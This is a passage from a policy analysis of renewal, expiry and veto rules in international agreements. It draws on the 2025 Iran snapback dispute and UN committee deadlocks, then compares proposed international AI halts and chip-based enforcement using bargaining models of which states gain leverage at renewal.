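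France, Germany and the United Kingdom triggered the procedure on 28 August 2025, seven weeks before their right to use it expired. They cited a stockpile of enriched uranium more than 40 times the agreed limit. They had earlier offered to extend the deadline if Iran restored inspectors' access, accounted for its highly enriched uranium and resumed talks with the United States. According to Security Council Report's *Vote on a Draft Resolution to Delay the “Snapback” of UN Sanctions* (2025), they said that Iran had not engaged with the offer. The three governments were also using the approaching date as leverage, but they were threatening to restore sanctions, not to end an agreement that Iran wanted to keep unchanged.

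On 19 September the Council rejected the resolution to keep the sanctions lifted. Algeria, China, Pakistan and Russia voted for it, nine members voted against, and Guyana and South Korea abstained, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution that Would Continue Iran Sanctions Relief*. A week later China and Russia proposed extending resolution 2231 for six months, which Russia described as a technical extension. Western members objected that the draft required nothing of Iran in return, and it also failed 4 to 9, with two abstentions. Both drafts were five votes short of passing, so no member needed a veto to block them. The sanctions were due back at the end of 27 September.

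### The dispute over whether the sanctions returned

China, Iran and Russia say that the sanctions never returned. In a letter of 18 October 2025, they argued that the three European governments had lost the right to trigger the procedure by ceasing to honour the deal themselves, and had not completed its steps for settling disputes. In their view, resolution 2231 expired that day and the sanctions ended with it. According to Security Council Report's *June 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026), the Europeans and their supporters answer that the notification was valid, so only the parts of the resolution that suspended the sanctions expired.

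The resolution's text gives the Europeans the stronger case. It requires only that a participant believe there has been significant non-performance, and it encourages but does not require use of the deal's dispute procedure. The complaint about procedure has some basis, since the Europeans started the dispute procedure in January 2020 and the participants then extended its time limit indefinitely. The resolution also doesn't specify whether a government that has broken the deal is still a participant, or who decides. A drafter could have avoided much of the argument by naming the states that could trigger the resolution's procedure and stating how they would lose that right.

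The restored sanctions have no end date, so Iran cannot end them by waiting. To lift them, the Council would need nine votes and no veto, so Britain, France and the United States each have an ordinary reverse veto again.

### Why inspectors need their own clause

The snapback formally restored the sanctions and the Council's Iran sanctions committee, but not the means of enforcement. The committee needs a chair and a panel of experts, and Russia and China can block both. It still had neither in September 2026, according to The National's *Russia and China oppose push to reactivate UN Iran sanctions committee* (2026). Britain insisted at the time that every UN member had to enforce the sanctions, while Russia said it would not allow them to return under any circumstances.

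Each attempt to revive the committee has depended on the voting rule for that step. In March 2026 Russia and China tried to stop the Council from discussing it and lost by 11 votes to 2, with two abstentions, according to Reuters' *US and allies clash with Russia and China over Iran nuclear program* (2026). They could not veto the discussion because it was a procedural matter. But when the United States drafted a report on the committee's behalf, Russia and China could object because the committee approves its reports by consensus, according to Security Council Report.

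The dispute then spread to the rest of the Council's work. By August 2026 the members had gone eight months without agreeing on chairs for the Council's committees and working groups, the longest such delay in its history. An analyst at the International Crisis Group, quoted in *Iran sanctions dispute paralyses UN Security Council in record eight-month deadlock* (Massoud, 2026), calls this Russian retaliation for the snapback, with implicit Chinese support. The World Trade Organization has a similar problem. A losing government cannot block a ruling alone, but appointing appeal judges requires consensus, and the United States began blocking appointments in 2017. By December 2019 too few judges were left to hear an appeal.

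A ban and its inspectorate therefore need separate treatment. When Russia ended the panel monitoring sanctions on North Korea in 2024, the sanctions stayed in force. A ban without inspectors still binds its members, but they know less about whether the others are complying. A government that suspects a rival of cheating has more reason to cheat as well, or to leave. So an opponent can weaken a permanent ban by ending its inspections, without winning a vote against the ban itself.

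Drafters can reduce this risk by giving the inspectorate the same duration as the ban, keeping its officials in office until their successors arrive, and continuing its budget at the previous level if members fail to adopt a new one. The Madrid Protocol goes further by letting each Consultative Party send its own observers to inspect stations, equipment and records in Antarctica. These inspections don't need a renewed mandate or a jointly appointed chair, so no state can stop them by withholding a vote. However, they happen only as often as governments choose to pay for them. Renewal is also an issue in proposals for AI chips that stop working when their licences expire, because whoever renews the licences could matter as much as whoever renews the agreement.

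### What the designs leave unsolved

| Design | If no decision is made by the deadline | Who can still block what | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Renewal by majority or qualified majority | The agreement lapses | A large enough bloc can block renewal | Outvoted states may leave |
| Transfer to a body that votes by majority | Depends on the new body's rules | More than a third of the votes in a body like the OPCW's conference | The new body may lack powers of enforcement |
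| Rollover that needs a vote | The agreement lapses | Anyone who can block renewal | Useless against a determined opponent |
| Rollover written into the text | The agreement continues for a short time | Nobody can block the rollover | Only postpones the decision, or makes the deadline meaningless |
| Automatic renewal | The agreement continues | The set number of objectors, or one party in a bilateral treaty | States may stay bound through neglect |
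| Continuation until a successor is in force | The agreement continues | States whose ratification the successor needs | May outlast its purpose |
| Snapback | The old sanctions return | One permanent member can block continued relief | Opponents may reject the result and obstruct enforcement |
| Review without expiry | The agreement continues | Anyone who can block a change | Little pressure on states that like the existing terms |

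None of these rules can keep a powerful state in an agreement it prefers to leave. The snapback clause did not stop the United States from abandoning the Iran deal in 2018, and the other participants could not replace the economic benefits that Iran lost. An outvoted member will stay only if leaving would be worse for it than accepting the renewal, and an indispensable member can still demand concessions by threatening to withdraw. A long notice period or a survival clause makes withdrawal slower and less rewarding, but only if the departing state respects those terms.

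## How long would proposed AI halts last, and who could extend them?

Researchers have proposed AI halts that end after five years, last indefinitely or continue until a technical problem is solved, but none of these proposals binds any government. If governments reached no decision, the limits would probably lapse under one proposal and stay in force under another, while a third would make AI chips stop working.

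In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) recommends a five-year agreement that its parties could extend by two years. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute offer a draft treaty of unlimited duration. The institute wants to stop governments and companies from building superintelligence, AI substantially smarter than people at every mental task.

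In July 2026, the AI Futures Project, a research group led by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, published Plan A, a scenario in which the United States and China slow AI development and later pause it. *Part III* of a series on secure chips (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) describes hardware that could enforce whatever limits governments agreed on, but only with fresh permission every few months.

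| Proposal | Term | Renewal rule | If no decision is made | Leaving early | Who can relax the limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finke | Five years | The parties may agree on two more years | The agreement apparently lapses | Four months' notice | A new organisation, under conditions the parties have accepted |
| Scher and colleagues | Unlimited | None needed | The limits stay in force | Twelve months' notice and the loss of large chip clusters | The United States and China, each with a veto |
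| Plan A | A pause from the mid-2030s, indefinite if necessary | No voting rule | The pause can continue | Either power could disable the other's AI chips | Governments, by negotiation |
| Aarne and Petrie | About three months for each set of rules | A majority of approving states can extend the existing rules | The chips lock down | A state's chips stop when their permission runs out | All the approving states |

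### Five years to agree on the conditions

Finke assumes that the NATO countries and China agree to cap the computing power used to train an AI system and can later raise the cap in steps. The difficulty is deciding when to raise it. He reviewed arms control and environmental treaties, including START and the Biological Weapons Convention, and found none that defined when its purpose would be fulfilled. Their exit provisions mainly dealt with states that wanted to leave before then.

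He judges possible conditions above all by accuracy, meaning how well they would show whether the danger had fallen. A fixed date is not very accurate, because AI may be no safer when that date arrives. But nobody can dispute that the date has arrived, and governments are used to such clauses. Progress in safety research would be a more accurate condition, but experts have not agreed on how to measure it.

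Finke recommends combining the two. The cap would apply from the start, while a new organisation worked out the conditions for raising it. He takes the idea from the 1985 Vienna Convention on the ozone layer, whose members committed to research before they knew enough to agree on specific cuts. Because AI develops much faster than the ozone layer was thinning, he would impose the limits first and postpone only the conditions for relaxing them.

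The five years are therefore a deadline for agreeing on the conditions, not the planned length of the halt. If the parties accept the organisation's proposals, the cap stays until AI developers and governments meet the conditions, which could take many more years. If the parties cannot agree, they may extend the agreement by two years or terminate it.

Finke does not say what would happen if some parties wanted to extend the agreement and others wanted to end it. It would presumably lapse, since he recommends that it end after five years. He also does not say whether the parties could extend it more than once.

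He wants the parties to approve the conditions, instead of leaving them to the organisation alone, because some governments will fear AI more than others. A government might refuse to join if it expected the organisation to impose conditions that were, in its view, far too strict or too lax. If agreement among all the signatories looked too unlikely, the treaty could name a subset whose consent would be enough to move to the next phase.

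Finke doesn't name the members of this subset or say whether they could also decide on the two-year extension. If they could decide only whether to accept the conditions, a signatory outside the subset might still be able to block the extension.

As Finke warns, an expiry date would also give companies and campaigners a known time to press governments about renewal. AI developers confident that the halt would end could prepare by, for example, building data centres, and then expand their training runs as soon as the cap disappeared. The parties might have to restrict these preparations too, which would make the agreement harder to enforce.

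Ending the halt on a condition instead of a date would not remove the pressure. Companies would have a strong financial interest in meeting the condition on paper, whether or not the danger had fallen. If the condition were a period without serious AI accidents, someone who wanted the halt to continue could cause an accident. Finke also considers making the end of the halt depend on a joint international AI project. If the project required a particular state to take part, that state could keep the agreement in force by staying out.

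### Unlimited duration with two vetoes

Scher and colleagues accept that a pause of about five years might reduce the risk substantially, but they doubt it would be enough. Nobody knows how long it will take to learn to control superintelligence, so they want an agreement that could last for decades. Article XV of their draft therefore gives it unlimited duration.

The proposal leaves the exact conditions for lifting the restrictions open to debate. Its suggestions include a safety research field with a record of success over several years, strong controls on misuse, and an internationally monitored AI project. An Executive Council, initially made up of only the United States and China, would make the decision.

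The council would decide by consensus, and its amendments would take effect for every party. Other governments could attend a review conference every three years. They could also recommend amendments, but the council would not have to adopt them. Scher and colleagues keep the council small so that it can change the rules quickly. It could admit more members, but each new member would also have a veto.

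The draft bans training runs that use more than 10²⁴ floating-point operations, the calculations that chips perform. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released in December 2024, took about three times that many. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need written approval from both an American and a Chinese inspector, and smaller ones would need no permission. A technical body could change these thresholds, but either government could veto the change. Neither government could therefore relax the halt alone, which gives each a reverse veto.

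The agreement would not expire, but some measures under it would. In an emergency, the head of the technical body could change a threshold immediately, but the change would last only 30 days unless the council approved it. Suppose researchers discovered a method that made runs of 10²³ operations dangerous, and the head banned them in March. If China or the United States withheld approval in April, the old threshold would return.

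The head of the technical body would also need the council's consent to take office, and would serve a four-year term, renewable once. The article that creates the post does not keep the incumbent in office if the two governments cannot agree on a successor. The governments would also have to agree on the budget. Disputes over appointments have held up the Security Council's committee on Iran and the World Trade Organization's appeals.

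### A fixed cap weakens over time

Even if a halt never expired, a fixed cap on computing power would restrain AI less each year, because researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable systems with fewer calculations. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of calculations needed for a given level of capability has fallen by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a training run at the cap after five years would match the capability of a run with about 240 times as many calculations at the start.

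The draft therefore also restricts research into better training methods. The larger permitted training runs could use only techniques on an approved list, and inspectors would check for new ones. Scher and colleagues recognise that some progress may continue anyway, so the technical body would test new models and could lower the thresholds. Finke also expects AI to keep improving under his cap, because he assumes it limits only computing power.

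This makes the default outcome less protective than it looks. If governments made no decision, the cap would stay in force, but its effect would gradually weaken. A government that wanted faster AI development could wait and refuse to lower the cap, without having to vote to end the halt.

### Leaving early

Finke would allow a state to withdraw because of extraordinary events, as would Scher and colleagues, but they disagree about what consequences the state should face for leaving. They disagree largely because they have different expectations about whether countries outside the agreement could build frontier AI.

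Finke worries that a country outside the agreement might obtain enough chips to match the leading members and start building a data centre to house them. Members would then need time to respond. He chose a notice period of four months because the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about that long. A member that gave notice when construction began could be free of the limits by the time the data centre was finished.

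If no outside country had a realistic chance of catching up, Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause. He points to the relative success of the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which limited the size of warships. But any party could end that treaty for everyone, at the end of 1936 or later, by giving two years' notice. Japan gave notice in December 1934, and the treaty ended on the earliest possible date. Under a halt with a similar clause, a discontented state could not withdraw on its own but could end the agreement for everyone.

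Scher and colleagues would deal with states outside the agreement by denying them chips, imposing sanctions and, as a last resort, using force. They are more worried that one member's departure would lead others to leave and race to build superintelligence. Their draft therefore requires a departing state to give twelve months' notice and give up most of what it would need for such a race. It would have to remove or permanently disable its chip-making equipment and every cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025.

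Even after a state left, members could sabotage or bomb its facilities if there were credible evidence that it was trying to build superintelligence and they had first tried other measures. These terms would apply to every party, but it is hard to see how the others could make the United States or China hand over its chips.

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that such barriers may fail, since sanctions did not stop North Korea's nuclear programme after the country left the Non-Proliferation Treaty. They mention stronger options, such as the United States and China installing switches that let each permanently shut down the other's clusters, or governments requiring that new chips stop working unless several states regularly approve them.

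### A pause without a rule for ending it

The AI Futures Project presents Plan A as a recommendation, not a prediction. In the scenario, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Axios' *First look* (2026) quotes its call for an agreement among all the major powers, with a "verified slowdown" by the United States and China.

In Plan A, AI development would continue with limits until the mid-2030s and then pause once AI systems can outperform the best human experts. In their summary of an interview with Kokotajlo, Rodriguez and Cox write that the pause could continue indefinitely if researchers had not solved alignment, the problem of making AI systems reliably act as people intend. Solving alignment is therefore the condition for ending the pause, but somebody would still have to decide whether researchers had met it.

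*A short summary of ai 2040 plan a* considers a complete and permanent pause as an alternative, but predicts that it would eventually fall apart. It instead favors using whatever time an agreement provides to make progress on safety.

The critique *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that Plan A has no procedure for settling disagreements between governments. It cites a scene set in 2031, in which a Chinese company makes progress on AI that keeps learning while people use it. Chinese regulators find the method acceptable, but American regulators want to ban it. The American president and Xi Jinping bargain and threaten each other until Xi agrees to ban it if the United States does too.

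As a general rule in the scenario, governments ban a training method everywhere if a majority of nations, "weighted by bargaining clout", consider it unsafe. If they used the same rule to end the pause, the outcome would depend on how much pressure each government could apply. Part of that pressure would come from the ability of the United States and China to destroy each other's computing power, though each would expect retaliation.

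One of Plan A's authors replied that the team had debated how much structure to impose and had deliberately left governments to settle disputes case by case. The author thought this would still be much better than the present situation, and offered to adopt a better procedure if someone could devise one. The critic doubts that the United States and China would accept any procedure. A rule that suited Washington would tend to be unacceptable to Beijing, and neither would want other countries to have the deciding vote.

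### Chips that stop when permission runs out

Aarne and Petrie describe AI chips whose limits would tighten rather than lapse if governments did not renew them. Each chip would work alongside a secure processor that enforced rules, such as a cap on training. Governments would issue the rules as software updates, each valid for perhaps three months. If the chip's owner did not install a new update in time, the chip would lock down.

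The short terms are meant to make everyone follow the latest rules. If old updates never expired, a state could delay installing a stricter one until its rivals had installed it, and for a while only its own chips would be free of the new restrictions. The first updates might last just a month, so that engineers could quickly correct any faults.

A small group of approvers, probably major states or blocs, would all have to sign each new set of rules. Aarne and Petrie considered letting a large majority change the rules, but they expect major states to insist on a veto. Without one, the other approvers could, for example, slow down a type of chip that only one country used.

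This veto creates what Aarne and Petrie call a hostage problem. If one approver refused to sign the next update, every chip would lock down when the current update expired. The approver could use that threat to win large concessions from states whose economies relied on the chips. The danger would be greatest if the approver had secretly found a way around the controls on its own chips, because it could then disable everyone else's and keep its own running.

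Their remedy is to make the existing rules easier to extend than to change. New rules would still need every approver's signature, but a majority could extend the current ones through a technical rollover that no single state could block. If the approvers were the United States, China and the European Union, and China refused to sign an update, the other two could keep all the chips running under the old rules.

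If an extension needs a majority of three approvers, any two could block it by refusing to sign, and could use that threat to make demands of the third. Carrying out the threat would lock down their own chips too. Aarne and Petrie note that some people might welcome this leverage if the two used it to demand safer AI or a fairer distribution of its benefits.

Letting any one approver extend the rules would prevent such collusion but create a different risk. If all three agreed on stricter rules after a dangerous discovery, one of them could secretly sign an extension of the old rules and use it in some of its data centres, where the chips could not detect that a newer update existed. Chips could be made to report which rules they were running, but a government could claim that some had been lost in transit and use them in a secret facility. Aarne and Petrie also suggest devices that would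 refuse to sign two conflicting updates, though the details need further research.

Another way to weaken the threat would be to replace the complete lockdown with a basic set of permanent rules. After an update expired, a chip could still run existing AI systems, but its owner could not use it to develop new ones. Businesses could keep working while governments negotiated. Aarne and Petrie think this would be very difficult to build into the first versions of the technology. They also expect major states to object to being shut out of frontier research indefinitely.

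If nobody acted, a treaty's halt could expire while the chips that enforce it kept its limits in place. After a five-year halt lapsed on schedule, for example, governments would be legally free to allow larger training runs, but the chips would block them until every approver had signed new rules. Any one approver could prolong the halt in practice by refusing to sign. Drafters who wanted the treaty's expiry date to be final would have to ensure that the chips were programmed to relax their limits on that date without another signature.

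## Would an AI halt that needs renewal give one state leverage?

A renewal date would give one state leverage over an AI halt if the halt could not continue without that state's consent and a lapse would hurt that state less than the others. In a deal between the United States and China, expiry would add little leverage, because either country could already end the halt by leaving. Expiry would add the most leverage for minor members of a treaty that every party had to renew. If a majority could renew the halt, only a state whose participation the others needed would keep much leverage.

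No government has ever had to renew an AI halt, so these answers rely on bargaining theory and on cases that are only partly comparable.

### A deal between two powers

If only the United States and China agreed to a halt, neither could keep it going alone for long. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused by itself, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. The halt would therefore depend on both countries, and either would get about as much leverage from threatening to leave as from threatening not to renew.

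Under the formula for dividing the gains from renewal between two parties, the state that gains more pays half the difference to the other. If the halt is worth 12 to one country and 2 to the other, the first pays the second 5, whether the second threatens to withdraw or to let the halt expire. If both gain 12, neither can expect a payment.

An expiry date would still make the halt more likely to end. If a trade dispute kept the two governments from meeting to renew it, the halt could lapse by default, much as START did in 2009 although both sides wanted a successor.

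Expiry could also let a state leave without the penalties for withdrawal. Under the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, a state that withdraws has to give up its large chip clusters and chip-making equipment. If the same treaty had a five-year term, a state could refuse to renew when the term ended and keep its chips. Drafters who want to deter states from leaving would have to attach the same terms to a refusal to renew.

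Even without an expiry date, the draft would give the United States and China some leverage, because a surprise inspection of a suspected site needs the consent of both. Either could block an inspection on its own territory or ask for something in return for allowing it. The draft reduces this leverage by letting both countries do their own verification, which would draw on their intelligence services.

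### A wider treaty renewed by unanimity

Finke assumes a halt whose members are the NATO countries and China. If renewal required every member's agreement, any one of more than thirty governments could block it. Most of these countries have no company near the frontier of AI. If one of them left, the halt would continue almost unchanged, so threatening to leave would give it very little leverage. But if it could block renewal, it could free the United States and China to resume training. A halt that expires unless all members renew it would therefore give such a state leverage it could not get any other way.

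A state seeking leverage from the renewal would also have to convince the others that it was willing to let the halt lapse. A small country that feared advanced AI would not be willing, but one that thought the danger remote might be. It could then make its consent to renewal depend on concessions on other issues, as Hungary did with the European Union's sanctions.

The more states have to consent, the more likely it is that one of them thinks the danger is remote. In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) make this point about new rules for AI chips. If every approver has to sign the rules, the approver most tolerant of risk largely determines how strict they can be, and a larger group will generally include a more tolerant approver.

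### A wider treaty renewed by a majority

If a majority could renew the halt for everyone, the other members could outvote a small state that asked for payment. They could also outvote the United States or China, but either might respond by withdrawing. If the other members would not continue the halt without that country, its threat to withdraw would give it nearly as much leverage as a veto. Majority renewal would therefore cut the number of states with serious leverage from more than thirty to perhaps two, but it would do little to weaken those two.

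The United States and China might also insist on a veto before joining. Aarne and Petrie suggest that states might accept being overruled by a large majority if they were uncertain enough about which state it would happen to. The United States and China can have little doubt that it would be one of them, since a halt on frontier training would restrict them more than anyone else.

A possible compromise is to require a majority that includes both powers, similar to the Montreal Protocol's requirement of a majority in each of two groups. Only those two powers would keep a veto.

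### Which state could ask for the most?

Among states that can block renewal, the one that gains least from it can ask for the most in return for agreeing. A state may gain little because it is well placed to resume training, with its data centres ready and its researchers still working together, or because its government is not very worried about the risk. These two reasons could apply to different countries. A technological leader might dread superintelligence, while a country some way behind might resent a halt that kept it there.

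Adjusting to a halt can weaken a state's position in renewal talks. In climate talks, countries without green technology can demand better terms, according to a policy brief from Harvard's Belfer Center. In an AI halt, a country that had kept its training facilities intact would be in a similar position. A country that had dismantled them, or moved its researchers to other work, would lose more from a lapse and would have to concede more.

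The following numbers are illustrative, since nobody has measured what governments would gain from a halt. Suppose all three states must agree to renewal, which is worth 12 to state A, 2 to state B and 10 to state C. If they split the total of 24 equally, each ends up with 8, so A pays 4, C pays 2 and B receives 6. Now suppose that before the expiry date B builds data centres that would let it resume training quickly, so that it would be better off by 3 than before if the halt lapsed. Its gain from renewal, before any payments, falls from 2 to −1.

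| Case | Gains of A, B and C | Total | Equal share | Payments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody prepares | 12, 2, 10 | 24 | 8 | A pays 4, C pays 2, B receives 6 |
| B prepares | 12, −1, 10 | 21 | 7 | A pays 5, C pays 3, B receives 8 |
| B prepares, and a lapse becomes worse by 1.5 each for A and C | 13.5, −1, 11.5 | 24 | 8 | A pays 5.5, C pays 3.5, B receives 9 |
| All three prepare equally | 9, −1, 7 | 15 | 5 | A pays 4, C pays 2, B receives 6 |

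B collects 2 more by preparing, so it should be willing to spend up to 2 on data centres that it may never use for training. A and C each pay 1 more, and the three states together are worse off by the amount B spent. The third case is probably closer to a real race, because a better-prepared rival makes a lapse more dangerous for everyone else. If all three prepare, the payments return to their original levels, and no state gains anything from the money it spent.

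Preparation also makes B's threat more believable. Before preparing, B would lose 2 from a lapse, so A and C could refuse to pay and wait for B to give in. Once it has prepared, B would do better under a lapse than under renewal without payment.

An expiry date rewards this preparation because B knows when it will need to be ready. It can prepare its facilities shortly before the date and make its demand when the others have little time to respond. Under a halt with no end date, B would have to keep its facilities ready for years or announce that it was leaving. If any two of the states could renew the halt, A and C would renew it without B, and B's preparations would gain it nothing unless it could credibly threaten to leave.

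The deadline could also discourage useful investment, as it does in models of climate agreements. Harstad (2012), in *Climate Contracts*, finds that the best contract compensates by becoming tougher as it nears expiry. By analogy, a halt could tighten its limits on new data centres in its final year, when states would gain most from preparing to resume.

The analogy does not cover every investment. Research that makes advanced AI safer would make a lapse less frightening, so it could improve the bargaining position of the country that did it.

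### How growing computing power changes the bargain

The gains from renewal would also change during a halt. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause between a leading country and a follower six months behind. The follower advances through its own research and by learning from the leader's work. During the pause, both countries stop making their AI more capable but keep adding chips, and their computing power doubles every six months.

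If the follower secretly resumed development at the start of the pause, it would need 12 months to reach the leader's frozen level. After a year of compliance it would need 8.61 months, and after two years 5.74. The gap in capability stays the same throughout, but the longer the follower complies before resuming, the less time the leader has to discover the breach and restart its own programme.

Gan assigns each country a payoff of 2.5 if both pause, 1.0 if both race, and 3.2 if it advances secretly and the other country does not respond in time. If the other country responds in time, both race again and the cheat gets 1.0. Cheating stops being worthwhile when the chance of being discovered in time reaches about 32 percent, because 0.32 × 1.0 + 0.68 × 3.2 is roughly 2.5.

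As the time to respond shrinks, the countries need more intensive monitoring to keep that chance at 32 percent. Neither will pay more for monitoring than the 1.5 it gains from pausing instead of racing. Under Gan's cost assumption, monitoring costs more than that gain once the follower can catch up in less than 6.89 months, which happens at month 18.9.

| Month of the pause | Follower's catch-up time (months) | Payoff from pausing, after monitoring costs | Gain over racing |
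|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 1.64 | 0.64 |
| 6 | 10.25 | 1.49 | 0.49 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 1.30 | 0.30 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 1.04 | 0.04 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.70 | −0.30 |

If the agreement also commits the follower to match the leader's safety research, and the countries can verify this, cooperation remains possible until month 25.5. The research lowers the chance of catastrophe under the pause, which makes the pause more valuable and cheating less tempting.

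Review dates in this model work much like expiry dates. The leader proposes a level of monitoring, the follower accepts or refuses, and refusal leads to a race. Gan solves each date separately, as one "review block", and holds the countries' payoffs fixed. He does not model a series of renewals or any renegotiation, though he suggests that repeated renewal could help, since each country would have future cooperation to lose. The model also has no side payments. It can show how much there would be to bargain over at each date, but not how the countries would divide it.

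On these figures, a country that wanted a concession should ask for it early. At month 12 its partner would gain 0.30 from continuing, so it could give something up and still come out ahead. At month 18 the partner would gain only 0.04, and almost any demand would end the pause. Removing the review dates would not help, because by month 24 both countries would rather race than pay for adequate monitoring.

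In the model, a scheduled end can make secret cheating less attractive, although it also makes open preparation more attractive. The leader restarts on that date whether or not it has discovered any cheating, so a secret programme cannot overtake it if less time remains than the follower needs to catch up. Gan suggests an earlier restart as one way to make a long agreement safer.

The months depend heavily on assumed inputs. The six-month lag and the 12-month catch-up time come from judgements by the AI Futures Project. Gan chose the national payoffs and the cost of monitoring for illustration, and says no evidence guides the values he places on survival and strategic control. If monitoring cost twice as much, the countries could not sustain a pause. At half the cost, they could sustain one until at least month 31.8. If computing power doubled every three months, the limit would fall to month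 10.9.

The limit would also come sooner if the rivals were more evenly matched. At the start, a follower with as much computing power as the leader, but still six months behind, could catch up in 4.4 months. At the assumed cost of monitoring, the two could not begin a pause.

Gan also has to assume that passing the leader's frozen level is decisive for the follower. In his simulation, a follower that cheats from the first day overtakes the paused leader, but the leader restarts on schedule and is still first to reach the final milestone, AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. If only reaching that milestone first mattered, the follower would gain much less by cheating.

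Fear can weaken a state's position, as one variation of the model shows. The main example puts the chance of catastrophe at 40 percent if both countries race, while the scenario behind the model implies 80 percent. At 80 percent, the leader would rather stay paused than race in response to a secret advance, so the follower has no reason to fear the leader's response. The leader would be willing to restart only after 6.1 months of safety research, and cooperation would be possible from then until month 10.4.

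### How closely do Syria and 1995 fit?

Russia lost almost nothing it valued when it ended the Syrian aid mandate. The harm fell on civilians in north-west Syria and on the governments that wanted to help them. A state that ended an AI halt, by contrast, would free its rivals to race too. If it feared that race, its threat to end the halt would be much weaker. In the example, if fear raises B's gain from renewal from 2 to 10, the formula gives B less than 1 instead of 6.

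This protection depends on what the blocking government believes. It may think the danger is exaggerated, expect to win the race, or gamble that the others will give in at the last moment. Expectations also matter in Gan's model, where a race remains a stable outcome even when a pause would benefit both countries, because each will race if it expects the other to.

A lapse in an AI halt could also be harder to repair. UN trucks returned to Bab al-Hawa about two months after the mandate ended. If a company trained a much more capable model during a two-month gap, governments could not undo that advance by restoring the halt. Members that understood this might concede a great deal to avoid even a short lapse, so a state that threatened to block renewal and had little fear of AI could demand more than Russia could.

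The extension of the Non-Proliferation Treaty is an encouraging precedent mainly for halts that a majority can renew. When its members extended the treaty, it had been in force for 25 years, its inspections were well established, and most members had come to rely on it for their security. Members of a five-year halt would have much less experience with it at the first renewal, and its inspectorate might have only recently begun work.

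The most powerful states also supported renewal in 1995. The five nuclear-weapon states lobbied hard to extend the treaty, which let them keep their own weapons. An AI halt would restrict the strongest developers most, so its supporters might have to win a renewal vote against one of the two countries whose participation mattered most. Smaller states could supply a majority for renewal, as they did in 1995, but their votes could not stop a superpower from resuming training.

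### The case for an end date

The best argument for an expiry date is that governments may refuse to sign without one. Finke expects governments to change their assessments of AI's risks and benefits faster than their views in most other policy areas, so they will want a plausible way out before they join.

The prospect of short terms could lead more countries to join. Battaglini and Harstad (2016), in *Participation and Duration of Environmental Agreements*, find that only large coalitions commit themselves to long climate agreements that avoid repeated hold-up. A country that stays out may leave the rest with a short and less effective agreement, which gives it a reason to join. Eichner and Kollenbach (2023) show that this incentive disappears if countries can cheaply use clean technology that takes little time to build, because hold-up then no longer matters. Neither paper models AI, so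 at most they suggest that founders could promise a long halt on the condition that every leading developer joins.

An end date also limits the damage from a mistake. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their halt would give up beneficial uses of AI and create some opportunities for authoritarian control, though they consider the current course more dangerous. If researchers found that AI was safer than governments had feared, or if a government used the ban on certain research to harass its critics, other members would want the halt to end. If the halt had no end date, the United States or China could keep it in force with a reverse veto.

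A halt might do some good even if it ended on schedule. In Gan's simulations, a 12-month pause by both countries, spent partly on safety research, lowers the chance of catastrophe from 80 to 27 percent, and a 24-month pause lowers it to about 7 percent. These figures assume that the first country to finish developing top-level AI also ends the danger from the other's programme. If both countries finish their programmes, the chance of catastrophe after a 24-month pause is still 79 percent.

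### The case against

A halt with a fixed end date may expire before anyone knows how to develop advanced AI safely. The race after the halt could also be faster than the one before it. If computing power kept doubling every six months, as Gan assumes, the countries would have about a thousand times as much after a five-year halt. They could slow this growth by limiting chip production as well as training, which would also give them more time to respond to cheating.

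An expiry date also gives every member a reason to prepare in case the halt ends. If a country doubted that the halt would last, it would keep its training centres ready rather than close them, and that would give its rivals a reason to doubt the halt too. An expiry date could therefore do a lot of harm even if the members renewed the halt every time and nobody demanded a payment.

### Which renewal rule does each worry support?

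The hardest choice is whether to let a single state veto renewal. A veto lets a state escape restrictions that others are using against it, but it also lets a state demand money in return for agreeing to renew. The others may not be able to tell which it is doing, since a state that wants payment can claim that the halt treats it unfairly.

| Main worry | Renewal rule it supports | Remaining problem |
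|---|---|---|
| The other members will use the halt against one state | Unanimous renewal | Any member can demand payment |
| A minor member will demand payment | Renewal by a majority | A leading power can still threaten to leave |
| A leading power will refuse to join without a veto | Renewal by a majority that includes both leading powers | Each can hold up the other |
| The halt will end by accident or too early | Automatic renewal unless a majority objects | Undecided states help to prolong a halt that may no longer be useful |
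| The halt will outlast its purpose | An expiry date, with a majority vote needed to renew | The halt may lapse because too few members vote |
| States will prepare for the expiry date | Automatic renewal, with tighter limits on preparation before each date | Inspectors have to find the preparations |

The halt could renew automatically for another two years unless the two leading powers, the United States and China, both objected. Neither could then end the halt alone, so each could hold the other to it. If an objection from either were enough to stop renewal, neither could hold the other to the halt, but each could again threaten to end it for everyone. With only two indispensable members, no voting rule can remove both dangers, and drafters would have to decide which is worse, a halt that ends too soon or one that lasts too long.
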